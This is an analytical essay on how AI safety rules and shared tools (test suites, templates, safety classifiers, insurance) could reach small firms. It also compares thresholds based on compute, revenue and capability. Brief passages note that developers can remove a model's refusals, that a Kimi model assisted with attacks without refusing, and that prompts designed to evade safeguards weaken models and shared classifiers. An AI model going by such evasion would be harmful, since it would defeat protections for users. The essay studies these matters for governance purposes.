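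A law can instead base duties on a company's revenue or spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate companies rather than models, and offer, as an illustration, a threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on advanced AI research and development. They argue that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models. Some dangers also involve the company as a whole, such as an employee sabotaging its security or a rival government stealing an important algorithm. They compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become riskier overnight if the bank's procedures fail. Their threshold deliberately exempts startups, and they leave aside narrow systems such as software that processes insurance claims.

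Of the possible triggers for safety duties, measured capability tracks the danger most closely. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, work with industry on a definition based on the abilities these laws are meant to address. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a perverse incentive in such triggers, because a developer could avoid new duties by never looking for dangerous abilities. The small model lab would also have to pay for an evaluation just to learn whether the law applied to it, unless the government did the testing.

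Rules based on use, like the EU's for high-risk systems, depend on what a product is for, and they can apply widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which defined a "consequential decision" so broadly that an employer advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment for the site's algorithm. Such rules also come too late for faults that arise in training, because the firm using a model can seldom detect them.

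The table applies each test to the two invented firms and to OpenAI.

| Test | Hiring-software firm | Small model lab | OpenAI | Whom the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | not covered | basic EU duties only | covered | developers of capable models with cheaper training; firms that build on rented models |
| Revenue or spending | not covered | not covered | covered | capable developers that are still below the line; small firms with many users |
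| Measured capability | not covered, unless it makes the model more dangerous | covered if tests find a dangerous ability | very likely covered | developers that test badly or not at all; harm that needs little capability |
| Type of use | covered | covered only if it sells a product for a listed use | covered only for products with a listed use | open-weight developers whose models others misuse; uses that lawmakers did not list |

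Moonshot's revenue in June was below the level at which California's heavier duties begin, so the company would not have needed a safety framework there even if its model had crossed the computing threshold. A capability test would probably cover it. Character.AI is hard to cover under any of the four tests. Its products needed no exceptional capability, and a companion chatbot doesn't obviously belong to any of the EU's listed uses. Lawmakers would have to add companion chatbots to the list, and they tend to learn that a use is dangerous after it has harmed someone.

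No single test works well for both the hiring-software firm and OpenAI. The EU uses two, one for models and one for uses. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, still lists which companies to include as one of the design questions for the state.

### Why compute thresholds weaken

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must need large computing clusters that someone monitors, and any model that a developer can train below the threshold must be safe enough to leave alone. Distillation undermines the second condition because a developer can train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" and give it some of the teacher's skill at a small fraction of the cost.

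Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A firm then trains the model further on 100 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers, which adds about 1.8 × 10²² operations, or less than 1 percent. The total is about 2.7 percent of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, even if the stronger model's own training exceeded that threshold. The firm's model won't match the stronger one at everything, but it may come close on the tasks that the answers cover.

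Moonshot may be an example. Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the company covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. With distillation, some of a model's ability can come from computing power that another company paid for. But distillation alone doesn't show that a company's training run fell below a threshold, and Moonshot's models are very large.

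Training also takes less computing power as methods improve. The small model lab is a factor of 77 below California's threshold. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved each year, the lab could match one of today's threshold-sized models in a little over six years without a bigger budget. If the requirement fell tenfold each year, the lab could do so in less than two.

Using results for more than 5,000 open models, Puri found that the model size needed to average 35 percent across six benchmarks fell by about a factor of ten in a year. Size is related to training compute but is not the same, because a developer can train a small model on more text. Puri also acknowledges that some developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks. The result is better evidence that capable models are becoming cheap to run than that they are becoming cheap to train.

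A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the threshold laws and finds that none attaches a duty to the computing a model does when it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding in 2024 and almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used in the original training, so a firm can greatly change a model's risks while adding little to the total.

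Lowering the threshold would stop legitimate users such as call centres before it stopped fraudsters. In Puri's comparison, ordinary work such as transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures needed more computing power than the abuse campaigns did.

Defenders think thresholds are worth repairing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it when it has a good chance of getting caught. That addresses secret training runs but not cheap ones. To cover those, regulators need to revise the definition as methods change, which is easier in the EU than in California. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the European Commission can itself amend the EU's threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware, while California's law requires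 only a yearly reassessment.

### Duties for downstream developers

A firm can make someone else's model riskier by modifying it, without a large training run. Williams and colleagues consider three responses: regulating the modifiers directly, making the original developers responsible for foreseeable modifications, or relying on voluntary guidance and the ordinary law of negligence. They recommend guidance now, and duties on original developers wherever governments regulate those developers. They would add direct duties for some modifiers only if evidence of harm accumulates.

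Making the original developer responsible spares small firms the paperwork, but they could lose access to its models. A developer that is responsible for its customers' changes has a reason to forbid fine-tuning or to keep long records of what customers do. The approach also works poorly for open-weight models, because the developer can't supervise the copies.

If direct duties became necessary, Williams and colleagues would apply them only to downstream firms that changed a model already subject to regulation. The firm must also have knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way, or have some other reason to believe that its changes created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer or heavy use of computing power, perhaps 10 percent of the threshold for the original model. Such a firm would register with the authorities, then show either that its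 changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk.

The hiring-software firm would have no duties under this scheme as long as it left the model's safeguards alone. A team of five that removed the refusals from a regulated frontier model would have to register, even though it is smaller. This is the clearest proposal for a duty that follows risk instead of size, and it would not affect most small firms.

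The scheme has a gap for firms that weaken a model's safety training by accident. A firm that never tests for this has not knowingly altered the safeguards and has no reason to suspect a problem. Regulators could close the gap by requiring a short test after fine-tuning, but every firm that fine-tunes a regulated model would then have to run it. The scheme would also not cover anyone who altered the small model lab's model, because that model is too small for frontier regulation.

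### Where regulators should spend their time

The best reply to the risk-based view is that small firms can do harm, but regulators should spend their time where it prevents the most harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and expect regulators to remain short of technical expertise even if they have enough money. An agency with 50 specialists could assign five to each of ten developers. If it had to cover 5,000 firms, each specialist would be responsible for a hundred firms. If only the ten developers can build a model that helps someone cause mass casualties, the agency should concentrate on them.

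This depends on how far other developers lag behind. The table compares Kimi models from Moonshot with leading American models on four tests. The K2 Thinking scores come from a CAISI evaluation.

| Kimi model | Test | Kimi score | American score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | CVE-Bench (hacking) | 50.5% | 66.7% (Claude Opus 4) |
| K2 Thinking | SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 56.2% | 66.7% (Claude Opus 4) |
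| K3 | ExploitBench (hacking) | 32% | 76.2% (average of leading models) |
| K3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 65.7% | 66.4% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The gap in coding had almost closed by October 2026, but the gap in hacking was wide in July, when CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested K3 on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had warned at K3's launch that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability, and the government test confirmed this for hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 also helped with attacks without refusing, and suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if the teacher model refused to write exploits, because K3 would have had little to copy.

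Three months later, Moonshot's score on its in-house hacking test had risen from 33.3 to 81 percent. That test differs from ExploitBench, and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro still trails the best closed models. The 2026 evidence therefore supports the reply for the most advanced hacking at any given moment, but not the assumption that the lead will last for years. It also undermines the idea that the dangerous developers are simply the biggest companies. An agency that followed capability would need to add Moonshot, DeepSeek and perhaps a few others to its list, which would still be short and would include neither invented firm.

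The reply is weaker for harms that are not catastrophic. State attorneys general pursued Character.AI under consumer protection and privacy law, and they didn't need specialists in biological weapons. An equality regulator that examines the hiring-software firm's rankings doesn't take evaluators away from examining OpenAI. The two kinds of enforcement compete for public money, but much less for the same staff.

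Some rules already apply to firms of any size. The EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, and companies with such systems on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. ACT, which asked for relief on much of the rest of the AI Act, mentions no exemption for small firms and tells members to flag any such function immediately. A British bill that Williams and colleagues describe would create an offence covering AI models optimised to make child abuse imagery, with no mention of company size.

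The fixed-cost argument hardly applies to a ban like this, because the hiring-software firm complies by not doing what is banned. A small firm that sells a general image generator does have to spend money on filters and testing, but few people would excuse it from that work because it has only 12 employees.

### What data would settle the matter

The cases above show that companies other than the largest developers can do serious harm, but they don't show how often. Estimating that would require incident records that state the developer's headcount, revenue and place in the supply chain, and how many people used the product. Suppose firms with fewer than 50 staff caused 30 serious incidents among 10 million users, while large companies caused 60 among a billion. The small firms would have caused half as many incidents but at 50 times the rate per user, and exempting them would be hard to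 defend. If the rates were equal, regulators could reasonably begin with the companies that have the most users.

For catastrophic risk, the missing figure is how long an ability takes to spread from a leading model to one that anyone can download. Government institutes could measure this by running the same hacking and biology tests on every major release, open or closed. A delay of two years would leave time to study the danger at a few companies and prepare for its spread. With a delay of three months, regulators would have to plan for many more developers from the start. Regulators would also need to publish the staff hours each investigation took and what the company changed as a result, because the argument about scarce enforcement currently has no such figures to support it.

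## The case for shared tools and templates

Much safety work costs far less to copy than to develop. To create a test for a chatbot, someone has to work out what could go wrong, write thousands of prompts and check that the scoring is right. Another firm can then run the same test for little more than the price of the computing. Supporters of shared tools want a few well-funded bodies to produce tests, software and template documents for everyone, so that small firms can do the same safety tasks as large ones for much less money.

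ROOST, a nonprofit that develops free safety software, makes the case for shared tools in *Coop 1.0*, its announcement of a tool for reviewing harmful content. It argues that large companies each solve the same problems in isolation, while smaller platforms can't afford commercial suppliers or the engineers to build their own systems. Shared tools also appeal to some advocates of lighter rules, including ACT.

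Suppose a test suite costs €500,000 to develop and €5,000 for each firm to install and run. If 1,000 firms each built their own, they would spend €505 million in total. If they shared one, they would spend €5.5 million, or €5,500 each. But if every firm also had to spend €50,000 adapting the suite to its own product, each would spend €55,500, and sharing would not reduce the €50,000. The case for sharing therefore depends on how much of the work is the same from one firm to the next.

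### A template for developers behind the frontier

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has written a fill-in-the-blanks policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* lets a developer start with cheap public tests and run expensive ones only if a result is worrying.

Under the template, a developer considers its model safe from catastrophic misuse as long as three conditions hold. The model must score below a general capability threshold, a set of limits on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. It must also score below the "pre-hazard thresholds", a second set of limits on tests related to biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Low scores on these tests suggest that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The third condition is that the developer has not trained the model specially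 on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

METR left the limits blank and printed the scores of well-known models and human experts beside them as a guide. Suppose the small model lab sets its limits a little below those reference scores, most of which come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The limits and the lab's scores in this table are invented.

| Test | Subject | Lab's limit | First model | Second model | METR's reference scores |
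|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | 80% | 74% | 78% | GPT-4o 85.7% |
| MATH | mathematics | 70% | 61% | 67% | GPT-4o 76.6% |
| ProtocolQA | biology laboratory procedures | 50% | 44% | 53% | GPT-4o 57.4%, human experts 79% |
| BioLP-Bench | biology laboratory procedures | 17% | 12% | 15% | GPT-4o 20%, average expert 38.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 40% | 31% | 37% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

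The first model is below every limit, so the lab can release it after checking the training data. The second model exceeds the limit on ProtocolQA by three points. That one result triggers a full evaluation, even though the model is still weaker than GPT-4o and far below human experts. METR set cautious limits because simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

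A small lab could easily get this comparison wrong. METR's ProtocolQA figure for GPT-4o comes from asking the model each question 32 times and taking the most common answer. If the lab asked its second model each question only once, the model might score 49 percent instead of 53 and appear to pass.

The full evaluation is far more demanding. The lab has to find tasks a model would have to be able to do before it could cause serious harm, then try hard to get its own model to do them, including by fine-tuning it. METR suggests giving non-experts harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, and comparing how well they do with and without the model. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the results.

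The lab must repeat the evaluation at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. If the last evaluated model took 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a model trained equally efficiently would need a new evaluation at 5.2 × 10²⁴. If better methods made each operation twice as effective, the new model would need one at 2.6 × 10²⁴.

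METR allows developers, in some cases, to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing its general skills with those of a model someone has already tested. One published evaluation of a popular open-weight model could therefore save dozens of small labs from repeating the same work.

The template's limits are out of date. It uses the best models of early 2024 as its example of the frontier, and many free models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, are now better. A lab that wants customers in 2026 will probably have to build a model that exceeds the limits, and would then have to run a full evaluation on a model weaker than ones already free to download. The limits are still safe, but they no longer separate the labs that need an expensive evaluation from those that don't. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same problem across the field, with models improving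 faster than the evaluations meant to measure them.

If the limits were raised to the level of the best open-weight model, one company's release of a dangerous open-weight model would allow every other lab to build an equally dangerous one without a full evaluation. It would be safer to set the limits some way below the level at which experts expect real danger, and to raise them only when tests of stronger models justify it.

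METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a longer template that draws on the EU's code of practice, offers newer reference points. For biology, it names Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers took precautions because the models might have reached a dangerous level. For hacking, it describes a model that succeeds half the time on problems that take a typical expert eight hours. The small model lab could set its new limits well below these levels.

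The lab could not easily adopt the longer template as a whole. A developer whose model reached the biological danger level would have to check the identity of users who wanted advanced help with chemistry or biology, and confirm that thousands of hours of adversarial testing had found no universal way past the safeguards. It would also have to keep the model's weights private, but the lab's business depends on publishing them. METR stresses on its page *Published company policies* that both drafts are illustrations and not recommendations, so a lab that fills in the blanks remains responsible for the numbers it chooses.

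### Free tests and the software to run them

A lab that adopts METR's short template needs software to run the tests. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, offers a free package called *Inspect*. According to its documentation, *Inspect* can prompt a model, let it use tools, hold long conversations with it and have a second model grade its answers. The package, *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), has an MIT licence, which allows commercial use. A companion library of ready-made tests is actively maintained, and its latest version, *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), came out on 23 November. In June 2026 UK AISI added an Engineering Playbook that explains how to build the infrastructure around the tests.

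The software is free, but a firm still pays for each answer from a model it rents. RISE (2026), a research group at the University of Basel, spent about $453 on 60,896 requests to AI models for a humanities benchmark. At that rate, less than one cent per request, a safety test with 12,000 prompts would cost roughly $90 before scoring. Tests in which a model works through a long task cost more because they generate more text. Staff time is still likely to be the larger expense. An engineer paid $75 an hour who takes two weeks to learn the software and set up the tests would cost the firm $6,000.

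The firm must also decide which tests matter and what the results mean. A model might score 53 percent on ProtocolQA when tested with Inspect, but someone at the firm has to judge whether that is dangerous. Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, a funding page by the library's maintainers, lists users ranging from UK AISI, CAISI and METR to individual researchers. Most of them probably know more about testing models than anyone at a 12-person firm.

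AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, settles some of these choices for the firm. It tests chat systems on twelve categories of hazard and gives them safety grades. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes a free demonstration version with 1,200 prompts and open-source scoring, and practice versions with up to 12,000 prompts. The official test uses secret prompts so developers can't train their models on them. Only official results can be published under the MLCommons name, so a small firm can use the practice versions to find problems but not to advertise a grade.

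*The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that by 2026 MLCommons had benchmarked 109 models, and the main safety test was available in English, French and Chinese. A good rating doesn't mean a model can withstand attack. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when prompts were designed to get around its safeguards.

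The benchmark is much more useful to the small model lab than to the hiring-software firm. MLCommons designed it for general chat systems, and a tool that ranks job applicants could pass every question about weapons or hate speech and still discriminate against women. The hiring-software firm would do better with a free fairness toolkit such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AIF360, which compares a model's results across groups of people.

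### Classifiers and moderation tools

After release, a firm can use a safety classifier, a model that flags harmful messages. Many older classifiers work from a fixed list of harms. Newer ones apply a policy the firm writes, so a games forum can ban discussion of cheating while a film site allows descriptions of violence.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a free classifier of this newer kind, in two sizes. It takes a policy and a message, then gives a decision and the reasoning behind it. A firm can change what it blocks by editing the policy, without collecting thousands of labelled examples and retraining. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made policies for products that teenagers use.

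OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than its own, which takes a lot of time and computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16 percent of its total computing on this kind of safety reasoning. At that rate, a firm with a monthly computing bill of $10,000 would spend $1,600 on safety checks.

Smaller classifiers cost less to run. Shieldstral, which the French developer Mistral released in August 2026, has 3 billion parameters and fits on one consumer graphics card. It answers one yes-or-no question about each message, such as whether the message promotes violence, so a firm with ten rules has to ask ten questions. Ponak reports in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that the model did better with detailed policies than with short ones, so a firm that downloads it still needs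 someone who can write a good policy.

After a classifier flags a message, ROOST's Coop sends it to a human reviewer, records the decision and can report child sexual abuse material directly to the American clearing house for such reports. ROOST says one company using Coop estimates that it has cut the yearly cost of its safety tools by about 95 percent. That company serves tens of millions of people, so a small firm with a much lower bill to begin with may save far less. Kyodo, a messaging platform that ROOST presents as a small team, reports that Coop helped it catch threats it had previously missed. Both accounts come from ROOST's own publicity. A firm must run Coop on its own servers or pay another company to host it, and must find people to review the messages.

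### Government kits and first steps

Governments have produced simpler material for firms that don't know where to begin. In 2025, Singapore published a draft starter kit for testing applications built on language models for problems such as invented facts and leaks of private data. Britain consulted in 2024 on AI Management Essentials, a questionnaire that helps smaller companies assess how they manage AI. Australia offers guidance with templates for an AI policy and a register of the AI systems a company uses. Singapore's kit is closest to what the hiring-software firm needs, because it covers finished applications and not just the models underneath. The other two mainly help a firm organise its work, and a firm could complete them without finding a biased ranking.

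CSET recommends five first steps for organisations adopting AI: assess whether they are ready, set rules for staff who use their own AI tools, choose a suitable task, limit the project and decide what to protect first. An organisation may conclude from the first step that it should wait, and CSET cites early research suggesting that small businesses can gain by letting others go first. If it goes ahead, CSET advises it to give the system access only to the data it needs, try it on a small scale and not let it make decisions alone. An employer that buys the hiring software could follow most of this advice without a specialist, since much of it involves limiting what the software can do.

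### Shared reviewers

Templates and software can't provide an independent opinion. Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *SCOR*, propose that small and medium-sized companies pool money to hire experts for "Shared Ethics Boards". They also suggest standardised audits that a firm could buy one at a time. Small firms could start with two or three serious risks, such as privacy and bias, before taking on more.

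If 20 firms each paid €5,000 a year, they could buy 100 days of an expert's time at €1,000 a day, or five days for each firm. The fee would be 0.25 percent of the hiring-software firm's revenue. Five days is enough to examine how the firm tests its rankings, though probably not to repeat the tests. The expert would also learn from each review, and might recognise a mistake at the tenth firm after seeing it at the first.

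Torkestani and Mansouri had no pilot data for their framework. Their example of a working oversight board comes from SAP, a large software company with its own outside advisers and internal committee. A board shared by small firms would face difficulties that SAP's does not. The firms might be competitors who didn't want the same expert to see all their products, and a board that depended on their fees could lose money by being strict. Firms could reduce the second problem by paying for several years in advance, so that none could withdraw after a bad review.

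### Misuse by people who don't understand the tools

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the best summary of how companies use such tools, reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Before 2022, many of these people had never used a fairness toolkit or even heard of one. Since 2023, studies have found many more who use the toolkits in daily work and adapt them to their products. Users praised the toolkits for removing the need to build everything from scratch, which supports the basic argument for sharing.

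But the review also describes frequent misuse. In one study, data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. In another, people tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other details, such as attendance at a women's college or a gap in employment. In a third, people ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

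The hiring-software firm could make the same mistake. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified. The software shortlists 40 qualified men, 20 qualified women and nobody else. It has picked 80 percent of the qualified applicants in each group, so it passes the equal opportunity measure. But it has shortlisted 40 percent of all the men and only 20 percent of all the women, so it does badly on disparate impact, which compares those two rates. A toolkit can calculate both measures in seconds, but the firm needs to know which one matters for the job and the law, and why so few of the women counted as qualified.

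More than 120 of the studies found that even people responsible for this work often lacked the expertise for it. Deng and colleagues add that startups find it harder than large companies to get support for the work, because they are struggling to survive and have no dedicated team. The firms that most need free tools are therefore the least likely to have expert help in using them.

There is little evidence on whether the tools make products safer. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI may be more interested in it than their colleagues, and they may not know whether the tools they use prevent harm. Several of the reviewers work for Microsoft, which created Fairlearn, although their findings on misuse are unfavorable to such tools.

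Better design might prevent some mistakes. Many of the studies recommend that a toolkit explain what each measure captures and when to use it, and that it fit into the work developers already do. Nineteen proposed tools for a particular use, industry or stage of development, often with help from the people who would use them. One group worked with developers and compliance staff on a template for assessing an AI system's impact, and users found it practical and suited to the EU's AI Act. This tailoring takes effort, but a trade association could do it once for all hiring software instead of leaving each company to adapt a general tool.

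### Classifiers in unfamiliar settings

Classifiers seem easier to reuse than fairness toolkits because a classifier returns a clear result. But that result can be unreliable when a firm's rules or users differ from the ones the classifier's developers had in mind.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could apply policies they had never seen. Each model read a conversation and a policy and had to list every rule that the conversation broke. The easiest policies had about 16 separate rules. The next level had about 29, including exceptions and extra conditions, and the hardest expressed similar rules through invented concepts. The table shows how often each model produced exactly the right list.

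| Model and method | Separate rules | Rules with exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This measure is strict because a single mistake among 29 rules counts as a failure. If errors on different rules were independent, the free classifier's score of 42.3 percent would correspond to about 97 percent accuracy per rule. Its score of 2 percent on the same policies would correspond to about 87 percent, or nearly four mistakes in each conversation.

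A firm can get much better results from the same free model by asking about one rule at a time, but it has to know to do so. It also needs 29 requests instead of one, and someone must match the exceptions to the rules, as the researchers did for this version of the test. Other free classifiers did worse even with that help. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to follow custom policies, never got the full list right at the middle level.

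An experiment in *LPG* (2026) suggests one reason. The researchers took conversations that broke a rule and removed that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a specialised classifier, changed its verdict in only 36 percent of cases, while Qwen3-4B, a general model with half as many parameters, did so in 64 percent. DynaGuard-8B seems to have relied on ideas of harm from its training instead of the policy it was given. Ponak warns that such a model can do well on a benchmark whose rules happen to match its built-in judgment, then fail for a firm with different rules.

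*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that AI models changed some safety verdicts when researchers reworded a policy without changing its meaning. Of the models tested, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected on one policy and the most affected on another. A small firm therefore can't rely on a published ranking to choose the most consistent model and has to test candidates on its own policy.

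Borrowed classifiers also do worse outside the culture they were designed for. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) measured how well they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. Average scores were five or six points lower in Southeast Asian languages than in English. On prompts that required knowledge of local customs, taboos or politics, scores dropped by about 36 points, and the drop was almost the same when those prompts were in English. Translating a classifier's training data therefore addresses only the smaller problem, the difference between languages. Yet recent classifiers that cover 17 or 119 languages rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

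Local work can close some of the gap. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes a family of classifiers built around Southeast Asian cultures. The largest had the best results on the paper's cultural tests, and its scores differed by less than a point between the region's languages. This suggests that a shared tool can work well in a new region if someone pays to build a version for it.

More encouragingly, the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard reached 91.9 percent accuracy in one of the tests in *CourtGuard* (2026). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a multilingual exercise, concluded that AI judges show promise for a first assessment but that people still need to check subtle cases. This seems a sensible way for a small firm to use them. If a classifier reduces 10,000 messages a day to 100 doubtful ones, one employee can read those. The firm should also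 read a random sample of the messages the classifier allowed, because it will have wrongly passed some harmful ones.

### Relying on a few suppliers

If 1,000 firms share a classifier, anyone who finds a phrase that gets past it can use that phrase against all of them. Supporters of sharing can reply that the maintainers need to fix the fault only once, and that 1,000 homemade filters would probably have more faults in total. But the fix protects only the firms that install the update, and a team of 12 may not notice it.

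It also depends on someone being paid to make the update. The maintainers of Inspect Evals say they work on better tools and practices when they have capacity. ROOST started with $28 million, and its founders include Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord. Donors can leave, and large companies may favour tools for their own problems over tools suited to hiring software. Technical standards raise the same concern, because large companies can afford to send more people to the drafting meetings. A free document can also go out of date quickly even when nobody withdraws support, as METR's early-2024 thresholds did.

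Even the makers of shared tools lack some basic information about how well those tools work. Companies have used automated tools to detect child sexual abuse material for years, and in November 2026 ROOST announced independent research into the accuracy of such software. A small firm that installs it today has little evidence of its accuracy beyond the supplier's claims.

Free tools also offer limited legal protection. Unlike following a harmonised standard, running Inspect or filling in a government template doesn't create a presumption that a firm complies with EU law. The hiring-software firm could do both and still have to prepare its full technical file. Regulators could help by publishing templates that they promise to accept.

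The main argument for shared tools still holds despite these objections, because many small firms would probably do nothing without them. An imperfect test that finds half of a product's faults is better than no test, provided that the firm doesn't treat a pass as proof of safety. A firm that does may stop looking for the other half or use the product for more sensitive work, and the free test could then leave its customers worse off.

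### A trial of tools and expert help

Researchers could run a randomised trial to find out which of these happens. Torkestani and Mansouri outline a 6-to-12-month pilot that would compare firms before and after they adopted the SCOR framework. Without a comparison group, though, nobody could tell whether the framework had helped or the firms would have improved anyway as models and toolkits got better.

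A stronger trial would randomly divide 300 small firms into three groups of 100. The first would receive no help until the trial ended, the second would receive free tools and templates, and the third would receive the same tools and templates plus five days of help from a shared expert. After six months, every firm would examine the same practice product, in which the researchers had hidden ten faults. Outside testers would also examine each firm's own product. The trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 40 to 60 percent in the share of firms that found a particular serious fault.

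The researchers should record staff hours, false alarms and how often a firm declared a product safe when it still had a serious fault. If the tools alone helped firms find more faults without making them overconfident, governments could focus on funding the tools and keeping them up to date. If only the firms with an expert improved, the money would be better spent on people. If firms with tools alone missed as many faults as the first group but were more confident in their products, regulators should stop recommending the tools without training.

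## The case for relying on customers, investors and insurers

A small firm can ignore a voluntary pledge without penalty, but it depends on the company that supplies its model, the customers who pay it and the investors who fund it. Supporters of market pressure want these parties to ask for evidence of safe practice before they do business. Rune Kvist made this case to Fortune (2025). He has a commercial interest in it as a founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI products. He argued that top-down regulation is hard to get right, that large AI companies are already retreating from their voluntary commitments, and that insurance offers an alternative to both.

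Market pressure can reach firms that regulators lack the staff to examine, because most of those firms already deal with suppliers, customers or investors.

To see how the pressure works, suppose a retailer with 3,000 staff wants to buy the hiring-software firm's product. The firm earns €2 million a year from 30 customers, an average of about €67,000 each.

### The model supplier's terms

The firm is bound by its supplier's rules before the retailer appears, because it accepted them when it opened its account. If it rents its model from Anthropic, it has to follow Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which contains prohibitions for everyone, requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for certain products, such as consumer chatbots and services for minors. Employment is among the high-risk uses. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the policy requires that in these areas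 a qualified person review the AI's recommendations, that the use of AI be disclosed, and that there be independent safety controls.

The high-risk requirements may still not apply to the firm. Anthropic said in a policy update that the requirements cover outputs that reach consumers, not dealings between businesses. The firm sells its rankings to employers, and applicants never see them. If the firm added a chatbot that explained rejections to applicants, the requirements would cover the chatbot but apparently not the rankings that led to the rejections.

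Anthropic has a team that monitors use and enforces its usage policy. Under OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, people who break the rules may lose access. In March 2026, ConductAtlas recorded that Anthropic's terms let it slow or end a customer's access and block or change outputs without notice. If a firm's only product runs on one model, losing access could stop its business in a day, much faster than a regulator could.

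But a supplier can act only on what it sees, so its terms are better suited to catching deliberate misuse than to finding faults in an honest firm's product. A single message may show that someone wants to write malware, but bias in ranking applicants shows up only across many of them, and the supplier doesn't know which were qualified.

### The buyer's questionnaire

The retailer's purchasing department then sends a questionnaire. Large companies have long asked software suppliers how they store data, who can see it and what they do after a breach. For AI, the retailer might also ask which model the product uses, whether anyone will train a model on the retailer's data, how the firm tests for errors and bias, and whether a recruiter can overrule a ranking.

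If the firm has never compared its rankings for men and women, it now has a financial incentive to do so, worth €67,000 a year. The comparison would take two weeks of an engineer's time, which would cost far less.

ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* argues that stricter purchasing by large companies is making responsible AI a sales requirement. It gives no figures on contracts, but Deng and colleagues' review of industry practice also found that leading companies were adding responsible-AI criteria to their purchasing.

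Answering these questions can take a lot of work. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* describes startups writing separate assurances for each customer, hiring consultants and setting up one-off processes, with the customer still bearing some of the risk. Y Combinator lists a startup that sells certification and liability insurance together, on the pitch that AI startups can't wait six months for either. Both accounts are promotional, but they show that some founders and investors expect to make money by helping startups answer buyers' questions.

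A questionnaire also relies on honest answers. The firm could write that it tests regularly for bias, and the retailer's purchasing staff probably couldn't check. A certificate is meant to solve this by having an outsider check.

### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. An auditor checks the firm's management system, including its policies, who approves them and how it classifies risks. The price varies with the auditor and the organisation's size. Even a ten-person startup has obtained certification. If preparation and the audit cost the hiring-software firm an illustrative €30,000, that would be 1.5 percent of its yearly revenue.

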